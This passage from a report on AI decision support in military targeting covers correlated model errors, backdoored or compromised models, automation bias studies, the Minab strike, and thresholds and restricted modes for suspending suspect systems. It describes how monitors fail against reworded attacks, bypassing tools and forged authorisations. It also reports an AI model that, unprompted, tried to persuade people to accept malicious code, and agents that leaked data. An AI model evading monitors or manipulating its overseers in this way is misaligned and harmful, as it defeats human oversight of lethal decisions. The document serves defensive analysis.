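Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 percent of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A force that buys the two best models may therefore get a pair with unusually similar weaknesses.

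The correlation of 0.37 in the example is realistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, adding more models could never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they agreed.

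Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading their internal signals. With one of their two methods, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that share rose slightly. Using a more accurate checking model can therefore matter more than using one from another family. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent. That is only 17 problems, but more than twice the number predicted from the correlations between pairs.

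Retraining a model does not produce an independent one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges built from the same base model with different random starting points. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models in the same study.

People seem to share fewer errors than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the task. That comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so a misconception that most people share would not count as an error. Still, both results suggest that a blind analyst adds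 more to a check than another model of similar accuracy.

None of these studies used intelligence reports or battlefield pictures, and several of the models are now old. A force would have to measure shared errors on its own work.

### Planted errors are different

The studies measured ordinary mistakes, which models share because they were trained on similar material. An attacker chooses which error to plant, and nothing makes a clean model especially likely to repeat it. If an insider at one developer trains a model to ignore one type of missile launcher, another developer's model will probably still report that type about as reliably as any other. The measured correlations therefore understate how much a second developer's model protects against insiders, altered updates and secret loyalties. An attacker would have to compromise both models in the same way to get bad advice past the check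 unnoticed.

Other kinds of compromise could affect both models. Several developers may collect the same poisoned web page, and a false report misleads every model that reads it. Developers also use similar training methods, so their models could become misaligned in similar ways.

Staff can find some errors that AI models share without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of opposite statements, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and two models that both do so share an error. An intelligence staff could likewise ask whether a building is inside a base's fence and then whether it is outside. On three of the test datasets, the method exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims shared by two models' answers, after correcting for the models'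 tendency to say yes. It cannot expose a model that consistently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which is what a competent attacker would aim for.

### Buying from two developers

CNAS advises agencies that use AI in sensitive work to consider buying from at least two independent developers. If one model dominates, its misalignment could become a single point of failure, and the agency would have no comparable model with which to audit it. CNAS adds that the checking model must be competitive with the main one. Suppose the checking model in the targeting cell errs on 15 percent of cases instead of 5 percent, and still catches nine of the main model's errors a day. It would also flag 39 correct proposals, so about four out of five disagreements would be false alarms.

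Running a second model adds the price of another contract and can double the demand for computing power. Staff time may be even scarcer. Reworking 18 disputed targets by hand, at 8 hours each, would take 144 of the cell's 240 staff hours a day and leave about 20 minutes for each of the other 282. Setting the disputed targets aside would take much less time. The cell would lose 6 percent of its proposals, but half of those would have been wrong.

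CNAS weighs the benefits of diversity against economies of scale but does not discuss secrecy or delay. Adding a supplier means giving more outsiders security clearances and, for allies that buy American models, putting more foreign software on classified networks. A force can limit this exposure by running the checking model on its own computers, with no connection back to the supplier. Using two models also helps an attacker who only wants to slow the force down, because compromising either one is enough to create false disagreements.

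Delay need not be a serious objection to using two models. They can work at the same time, so when they agree, the staff wait little longer than the slower model takes. Disagreements take longer to resolve, but they give the staff a specific reason to wait.

On balance, CNAS's advice is sound for decisions that could kill people, mainly because it makes tampering at a single developer much easier to notice. It protects less well against ordinary error, and a force that buys two models should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation. If there is room for only one more check on a strike, having an analyst who hasn't seen the AI's advice examine a recent image is probably better than having another model read the same reports.

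### When two sources disagree

In the example, the main model is wrong in 9 of the 18 daily disagreements and the checking model in the other 9, so the staff have no reason to prefer either based on past accuracy. Engineers have dealt with this problem by designing systems that switch to a safe state without working out which source is right. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay and the crew can land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

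War does not always offer an equivalent of the red signal. A staff can usually delay a strike on a fixed building, but if two sources disagree about whether an incoming object is a missile, waiting may be the more dangerous choice. Commanders therefore need to decide in advance what each kind of disagreement will lead to, according to the harm that a wrong strike or a missed one would do. Where there is time, the staff can work through the dispute:

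1. Hold the action, and stop other units from acting on the disputed advice.
2. Confirm that both sources assessed the same object at the same time, using the same map reference system.
3. Trace each answer to its evidence and look for a record that only one source used.
4. Get new evidence that depends on neither source, such as a fresh picture or a report from someone who can see the target.
5. If the doubt remains, apply the default that the commander set and record the case as unresolved.

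When two models disagree, asking a third to break the tie is a poor substitute for new evidence. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but correct answers were often in the minority.

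The resolved cases can reveal a problem that no single dispute would show. If the two models are equally accurate, each should be wrong in about half of their disagreements. Suppose the main model is wrong in 15 of 18. Chance alone would make it wrong in 15 or more only about 0.4 percent of the time, so the staff would have good reason to consider restricting it.

Analysts also have to check some cases where the models agree, because errors that both models make never show up as disagreements. In the example, 6 of the 282 proposals the models agree on each day are wrong. Working out five of the 282 blind would take 40 hours and give analysts about a 10 percent chance of finding one of those errors.

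## Whether people notice bad AI advice

When an AI system and a second source disagree, an officer has to decide which to believe. Most of the system's proposals are never checked against a second source, and for those the last safeguard is the person reading them, who may notice something wrong. Experiments give some idea of how often people notice, though very few experiments involved soldiers.

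### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm, which is an error of omission. The fictional targeting cell would make an error of omission if it overlooked a missile launcher because the AI had left it off the list.

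Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even when it is likely to be better than one's own judgement. It often follows a visible mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even though it outperformed humans overall. A staff that has seen its AI make one serious error might therefore keep rejecting sound advice after the fault is gone.

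### Patriot crews in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile flying straight at the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

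These crews followed bad advice, but the crew that hit the Tornado had little to check it against. The aircraft did not respond to the battery's identification signal, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The usual example of the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, is the American cruiser Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

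The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account. Aegis recorded a plane climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But it did not identify the plane as an airliner, because identification was the crew's job. One operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That code had probably come from a different aircraft on the ground at the airport. Others reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. The inquiry suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

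The Vincennes crew misread correct data rather than knowingly overruling a recommendation, so the case is a weaker example of algorithm aversion than Kahn and colleagues suggest. It does show that accurate information on a screen may not help people who already expect an attack.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were aged 25 or under, had attended university, and had taken part in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

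After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds of the same task:

1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail.
2. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, gave its own identification. The participant also read that this adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested.
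3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds the participant got no advice. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77 percent | 52 percent |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the rounds analysed | 3.9 percent (20 of 516) | 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592) |
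| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3 percent | 18.2 percent |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4 percent | 45.1 percent |

The third row is the most useful, because it counts only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It may understate the cadets' advantage, because only people whose first answer was right could switch to the AI's wrong one, and cadets probably started with the right answer more often.

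Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. This is doubtful, because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them. But advice that is right or wrong at random contradicts a person's first answer only about half the time. A cadet who was right, heard the AI give the same answer and kept it would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. If so, most of the 44 percent is agreement, and the experiment reveals little about algorithm aversion.

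Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 percent) or a human (6.1 percent) made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and for ordinary errors they are right. But a compromised model with a well-hidden backdoor would also have passed extensive tests, so it would be described as extensively tested, which made cadets more willing to change their answers.

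### What the cadets did not face

The experiment cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference between the groups. During practice, the public did barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they were surveyed.

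The cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet served as officers. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers. The 10- and 7-second limits put some pressure on the first answer, but nobody was tired, under fire or responsible for a death. Participants always answered before hearing the advice, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to notice a launcher that the AI never mentioned.

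The errors in the advice were also random, whereas an attacker would choose a plausible error about a target that matters. And the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a subverted system might have given good advice on thousands of targets. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The cadets' 8 percent is therefore probably too optimistic for such a system.

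### Errors that reviewers can see and errors they cannot

Beck and colleagues ran a larger experiment, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 also cites. They had 2,784 online workers in the United States check ten figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the answers themselves and included deliberate errors. The results cover the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

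People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They spotted 82 percent of mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. One correct answer looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular rule, and only 21 percent of people accepted it. Not knowing the rules therefore led people both to accept bad advice and to reject good advice.

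Suppose again that 15 of the fictional targeting cell's 300 daily proposals are wrong. At these detection rates, reviewers would miss about 3 of them if the errors were visible in the picture, and about 10 if spotting them took knowledge the reviewers lacked. A wrong grid reference would be visible, but the picture may not show that a former barracks is now a school.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. Apparently to save work, they marked fewer figures as wrong than the other participants did, and they let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66, but a fuller analysis found no difference in accuracy. Still, a staff that requires a written reason for refusing a target but not for approving one should expect fewer refusals.

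A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

Studies that use online workers may exaggerate automation bias, because those workers have little stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Among those that found it, five used crowd workers, two gave experts tasks unlike their usual work, and three gave experts familiar tasks and found a much weaker effect. These counts add up to ten, not nine, so the survey has miscounted somewhere. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts familiar tasks.

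This suggests that trained analysts would do better than Beck's participants, although the studies differed in many other ways. Ziadeh and Knoche warn that searching images and text is tiring, and that tired people tend to look only at what the AI has highlighted. This warning applies to targeting because Maven highlights targets with yellow boxes.

### Time to judge a target

The Iran campaign began with more than 1,000 strikes on its first day, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers work in parallel, so each had more time than that to judge a target. If 20 reviewers had been on duty around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, but the Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, so the real time is unknown. Many of the targets had also been on lists for years, and Semafor reports that reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

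A single commander approving all of those strikes would have had much less time, only 86 seconds for each, without sleeping. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the AI systems may be unable to keep up. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These are informed opinions, and nobody has published measurements of how reviewers performed in the campaign.

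More time alone does not help much. Beck's participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure whether the AI was right or wrong. After adjusting for other differences, people who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers. Extra time is most useful to reviewers who have something to check the advice against.

### What is established about Minab

Within days of the strike on the school at Minab, critics blamed AI. A UN fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) described the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take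 all feasible precautions.

AI's role in the school strike is still unresolved. American investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, The New York Times reported in March. They gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By 23 October the Pentagon had still not published the findings. That day the retired general David Petraeus said that, in his own assessment, a person had made the final decision.

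According to Semafor's sources, the military has software that can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but reviewers normally request this only after noticing something odd. The comparison would probably have revealed the school, but it depended on someone already being suspicious.

If some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date entries, they made an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning to mean the record was current. This would be automation bias even if Maven never recommended the school as a target. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, though, Minab is weak evidence about how often reviewers trust AI too much.

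CENTCOM has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person, The Decoder reports. This could well have worked at Minab, since even Iranian business listings included the school. But reviewers may come to rely on the new checks as some apparently relied on Maven, and treat a target as safe because no software flagged it.

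### Advice that comes with arguments

In both experiments, the advice was only an answer, but a language model can also argue for its answer. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) cites research in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts who had an incentive to persuade. It also describes a test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, without being told to, tried to persuade people on a real software project to accept malicious code. The people were vigilant, and the attempt failed.

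Levy and colleagues list military decision support among the settings where such persuasion would be most dangerous, but they do not study it. Although one failed attempt on a software project is weak evidence about a targeting staff, it is another reason not to settle doubts about an AI's advice by asking the AI to justify itself.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Experiments give some support to having reviewers work blind. Ziadeh and Knoche cite three studies in which people relied on AI more appropriately or decided more accurately when they formed their own hypothesis first.

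Recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice can reduce automation bias, but it can also make people reject more good advice. Fogliato and colleagues tested this approach in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded an answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

Everyone in the West Point experiment made a judgment before seeing the advice, so the rates of 8 and 18 percent already include any benefit from this remedy. The experiment cannot show how much judging first helped because it had no group that saw the advice first.

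The targeting cell needs 8 hours to work out a target fully by hand, so it can do this for only a few strikes a day. In a quicker version, the reviewer would look at a recent picture of the building and write down what it is before opening the AI's proposal.

### Showing the sources

If the AI's advice comes with the evidence behind it, a reviewer can check one against the other. In Beck's experiment, the original table was on the same screen as the AI's answer. People still missed about one in five of the errors they could have found by reading the table, and more than two-thirds of those that required knowledge of the rules. The experiment had no group without the table, so we don't know how much showing it helped.

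Studies of explanations have mixed results. In some of those that Ziadeh and Knoche review, people trusted a model less blindly after reading about its training data and known biases. In others, such information had no effect or only added work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest the task explains the difference. Information about how a model works helped people judge predictions that combined many variables, but helped little when people could look at the text or picture themselves.

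This is a reason to show targeting staff the picture and the date someone last verified the entry, rather than the AI's reasoning. At Minab, a date several years old might have led someone to question the entry. But a compromised system that chooses which sources to display can leave out the one that contradicts it, so reviewers also need to be able to search the files themselves.

### Meeting failures in training

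Training can include cases where the automated adviser is wrong. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen a few wrong diagnoses in training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though the training did not eliminate complacency.

Beck and colleagues found no such effect. The AI's first three answers were all wrong for half of their participants and all right for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the remaining seven. Participants had to spot the first three errors themselves, though, and anyone who missed them had no reason to become more careful. Three unannounced errors in a short online task are also a poor substitute for training.

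The two results are compatible if people learn from failures only when they find out about them. An instructor training a targeting staff should therefore reveal each planted error afterwards and show what would have exposed it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had not had this kind of practice with false alarms.

Neither experiment used soldiers or errors designed by an attacker. A force could test its own staff on such errors by planting bad advice in training and recording how often they accept it. It should also include sound advice that looks strange and count how often staff reject it, because otherwise they could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

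## When to restrict a system and when to restore it

Reviewers miss some bad advice even when they are looking for it, and a commander who doubts an AI system will rarely have proof that it is compromised. The commander therefore has to act on suspicion. Disconnecting an uncompromised system would cut the fictional targeting cell's output by nine-tenths, while relying on a compromised one could send missiles to the wrong building. The choice depends on how likely a compromise is and how much harm each mistake would do.

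### The restriction threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the system is compromised. A commander loses *F* by restricting a sound system and *M* by continuing to use a compromised one. *F* is the value of the work the sound system would have done. *M* is the harm done by the compromised system's bad advice, minus the loss that restricting it would have caused anyway.

Restricting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and continuing has one of *pM*. Restricting is the better choice when *pM* is the larger of the two, which is the case when:

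*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the targeting cell's commander rates the harm of an ordinary day without the AI, with its 270 lost targets, at 1 (*F*) and the harm of a day relying on a compromised system at 9 (*M*). The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Lost targets matter more during an enemy offensive. If *F* rises to 6 and *M* stays at 9, the threshold rises to 6/(6 + 9), or 40 percent.

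Sometimes *F* is measured in casualties. The Cipher Brief, writing about Ukraine, points out that when a saturation attack sends more drones than defenders can deal with one by one, requiring a person to approve every intercept can cause more casualties than letting a supervised system fire on its own. A well-practised fallback reduces *F*, so a force that has one can restrict its AI on weaker evidence.

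Exercises without the AI can give a fair estimate of *F*. *M* is mostly guesswork because it depends on what an attacker would choose to do. If staff write down their guesses before an alarm, they at least have time to argue about them. Whatever the value of *F*, the rule does not override legal duties, such as the duty to verify targets.

Measurements of this trade-off are scarce, but one comes from online retail. *GATE-DT* (2026) describes a system that limits automated decisions when signs of trouble appear. In trials, the system prevented about 2.2 unsafe actions for each extra legitimate action it delayed. That is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than 0.45 (1/2.2) times as much harm as a needless delay, which is probably true of most decisions to use force. No comparable figure exists for a military system.

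### What an alarm is worth

An alarm may come from a failed known-answer test, a disagreement between sources or a mismatched signature. How much it should raise *p* depends on how often the check is right.

Suppose 1 percent of systems like the cell's are compromised, and a check catches 90 percent of compromises but raises a false alarm on 5 percent of sound systems. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 are compromised, and 90 of those set off the alarm. So do 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. A system that sets off the alarm therefore has a 90 in 585 chance of being compromised, or about 15 percent. If those 585 systems go through a second, independent check with the same error rates, 81 compromised systems and about 25 sound ones set off the alarm again. A system that fails both checks has about a 77 percent chance of being compromised.

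One alarm is therefore enough to pass the commander's 10 percent threshold on an ordinary day. During the offensive, the threshold is 40 percent, so the commander should wait for a second alarm.

The 1 percent is an assumption, since nobody has public data on how often military AI systems are compromised. It matters a good deal:

| Probability before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
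|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 24 percent |
| 1 percent | 15 percent | 77 percent |
| 5 percent | 49 percent | 94 percent |

A second alarm is weaker evidence if the two checks aren't independent. Suppose the second check repeats 40 percent of the first one's false alarms, perhaps because both use the same outdated map. Then 198 uncompromised systems set off both alarms instead of 25, and the probability that a system that sets off both is compromised is only 29 percent.

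A 90 percent detection rate is also optimistic for a hidden backdoor. If the check catches only 10 percent, a staff would learn almost nothing from either result, because an alarm raises the probability of compromise from 1 percent to 2 percent and a clean result lowers it from 1 percent to 0.95 percent.

### Alarms that the enemy causes

An enemy that cannot subvert an AI system may still be able to convince its users that the system has been subverted. It could plant a document with a clumsy hidden instruction where analysts are sure to find it, place decoys that make the AI and a second source disagree, or announce that it has broken into the supplier's network. If the force then stops using a system that was never subverted, the cell loses most of its output.

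If the enemy raises the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 50, the probability of compromise after an alarm is only 1.8 percent, hardly higher than before the alarm. Staff who are unaware of the interference will still put it at 15 percent and restrict the system. Those who know about the interference may start to ignore alarms, which would help an enemy that has also planted a backdoor.

The best defence is to give more weight to alarms that are hard to fake. Anyone who can place a decoy on the battlefield can make two sources disagree. An enemy would find it much harder to make a sound system fail a known-answer test if the answers are on paper in a safe, because they would have to interfere with the system or the test, and either would be a serious breach. A signature mismatch is also hard to cause from outside. Staff should therefore trace each alarm to its origin before they count it,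 and ask whether an enemy could have produced it without access to the system.

Commanders also have reason to keep their thresholds secret. An enemy that knows a single alarm will disconnect a system for a day can wait to trigger a false one until the morning of an attack, when *F* is highest. This does less damage if a single, easily faked alarm leads only to a mild restriction. A mild response also limits the disruption from ordinary false alarms. A daily check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will wrongly flag a sound system about once every 20 days, and staff who have seen several false alarms may continue to distrust the system after it has been cleared.

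### A ladder of restricted modes

Between normal use and disconnection there are several restricted modes, in which the system keeps some functions and loses others. For the targeting cell, they might look like this:

| Mode | What the AI still does | What the cell loses |
|---|---|---|
| Extra review | Proposes targets as before, but analysts work out the five most dangerous by hand | About 45 targets a day |
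| Narrower tasks | Proposes only targets that staff can confirm in a fresh picture, such as vehicles in the open | Staff time, since a target worked out by hand takes as long as ten AI-assisted ones |
| Search only | Finds and summarises documents, with links to the originals | All of the AI's proposals and rankings |
| Shadow running | Makes proposals that only investigators see | 270 targets a day |
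| Full disconnection | Nothing | 270 targets a day, and any new evidence about the fault |

The figure of 45 comes from the cell's 240 hours of daily labour. Five targets by hand take 40 hours, and the other 200 hours are enough for 250 AI-assisted targets at 48 minutes each. The total is 255 targets instead of 300, a drop of 45.

The milder modes do not remove every risk. Extra review covers only what the AI has proposed, so it would not reveal a missile launcher that the AI left out. A system that only searches can still leave a report out of its results. Shadow running produces useful evidence, but the system stays connected to the force's data. If staff suspect that a model leaks information or attacks other computers, as OpenAI's agents did, they should disconnect it completely.

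With a middle option, the threshold applies to each step separately, so *F* is the extra work lost by taking that step and *M* is the extra harm it prevents. Suppose checking the five most dangerous targets prevents two-thirds of the harm a compromised system would do. *M* is then 6 for extra review and 3 for going on to disconnect the system. The 45 targets lost to extra review are one-sixth of 270, so *F* is 1/6 for extra review and 5/6 for disconnecting after that.

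| Step | Threshold on an ordinary day | Threshold during the offensive |
|---|---|---|
| From normal use to extra review | 3 percent | 14 percent |
| From extra review to disconnection | 22 percent | 63 percent |

Both on an ordinary day and during the offensive, one alarm (15 percent) now leads to extra review, and two independent alarms (77 percent) lead to disconnection. Without the option of extra review, one alarm would have led to disconnection on an ordinary day and to no action during the offensive.

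Existing proposals for restricted modes mostly concern AI that acts on its own. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe four arrangements for AI in power grids and other infrastructure: the AI runs without routine human involvement, a person supervises and can override it, a person must approve each important action, or people set its goals and limits and it works within them. They suggest that operators may need to switch between these as conditions change. But a decision-support system already needs a person's approval for everything, so adding an approval step would not restrict it. Its restricted modes have to limit what the AI contributes to the decision.

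*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes five levels of restriction for military AI agents, based on a score that is updated throughout a mission. The score is the lowest of six measures, such as how closely the agents' beliefs match the operator's and how much they change course when corrected. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the operator checks more often, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only actions they can undo. Between 0.2 and 0.4, each action needs explicit permission, and below 0.2, the agents fall back on a predefined safe behaviour.

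In Sahoo's invented example, eight drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, the commander resets one drone's beliefs, and the score rises to 0.86 within 17 minutes of its low point. Sahoo's formula rules out this recovery because one of the six measures, the share left of a budget for irreversible actions, had fallen to 0.71. That share cannot rise unless the commander enlarges the budget, which the example does not mention. The ladder is still a useful model, but the score would be of little use for judging a subverted adviser that agrees with its operator and accepts every correction.

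A restriction also has to apply to advice already on its way to a unit. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an example from financial trading. An AI agent's order, approved under version 41 of its permissions, is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. The software that executes orders rejects the order because it carries the old version number. Shajari tested this only in simulated trading, but strikes could carry a similar number. If an officer approves a target at 9:00 and the staff restrict the AI at 9:30, a strike planned for 10:00 would go back for review.

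### Runtime assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce a method that restricts a controller faster than any person could.

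Runtime assurance adds to a system a monitor that detects approaching danger and a backup controller that then takes over. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a common version, the Simplex architecture, in which engineers build the backup conservatively so that they can verify it. The main controller can then be a neural network that nobody can verify. The monitor checks where the aircraft is heading, not why, so it gives the same protection whether the cause is a blackout, a software error or a backdoor. The monitor loses this advantage if an attacker can also reach it or its sensors.

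The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues explain this with a car driving towards a wall. A car moving at speed *v* and braking at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 400/16 = 25 metres. If the monitor waits until the car is 20 metres from the wall, the backup can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor must therefore start braking while the car is at least 25 metres away.

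This works in flight because instruments can measure height and speed, and physics predicts what will happen in the next few seconds. But no instrument measures whether a building is a barracks or a school, and the harm from bad advice may appear only days later.

Judgement about targets also lacks a reliable backup. Almost any jet about to hit the ground should level its wings and pull up, but holding fire can be the wrong response if a missile may be on its way. Robots have the same problem, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), because stopping suddenly while balancing or carrying a load can cause harm.

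Some rules in staff work are precise enough to monitor, though. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a monitor that checks where an action takes place, what happened before it and what the documents involved contain. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent that arranges medical evacuations takes four steps:

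1. It requests the protected medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line.
3. It changes the cargo list so that the free-text notes mention ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each step is acceptable by itself, but together they put ammunition under a medical emblem. The monitor blocks the last step because it combines all three kinds of information.

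Kekatos and colleagues ran nine such attacks in each of two simulated military settings. All succeeded without the monitor and none with it, and the monitor blocked none of the harmless missions. But it detected suspicious text only by matching a fixed list of words, so attacks worded differently might have got through. It also checks only actions that pass through it. In one experiment, three of the agent's tools bypassed the location rule, and in another, a forged authorisation satisfied a rule that should have stopped the agent.

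A similar monitor could protect the targeting cell by blocking any proposed strike that falls inside a listed no-strike area or relies on a database entry nobody has verified for a year. At Minab, the no-strike rule would probably have allowed the strike on the school, because the outdated record still listed it as part of the base. The rule about old entries might have stopped the strike if the verification dates in the database were accurate.

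Broader legal rules are harder to turn into code. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from ordinary language usually produces formally correct rules, but that these often fail to capture the intended meaning. People would therefore have to write and check such rules themselves. A monitor is a good way to enforce the few limits that a staff can state exactly, but it does not change who judges each target.

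### Permissions that return slowly

Some runtime assurance systems return control to the main controller as soon as the danger has passed. Others, which Hobbs and colleagues call latched, keep the backup in charge until a set condition is met. Returning control at once suits a pilot who has regained consciousness, but it is riskier when an enemy can make the danger seem to have passed.

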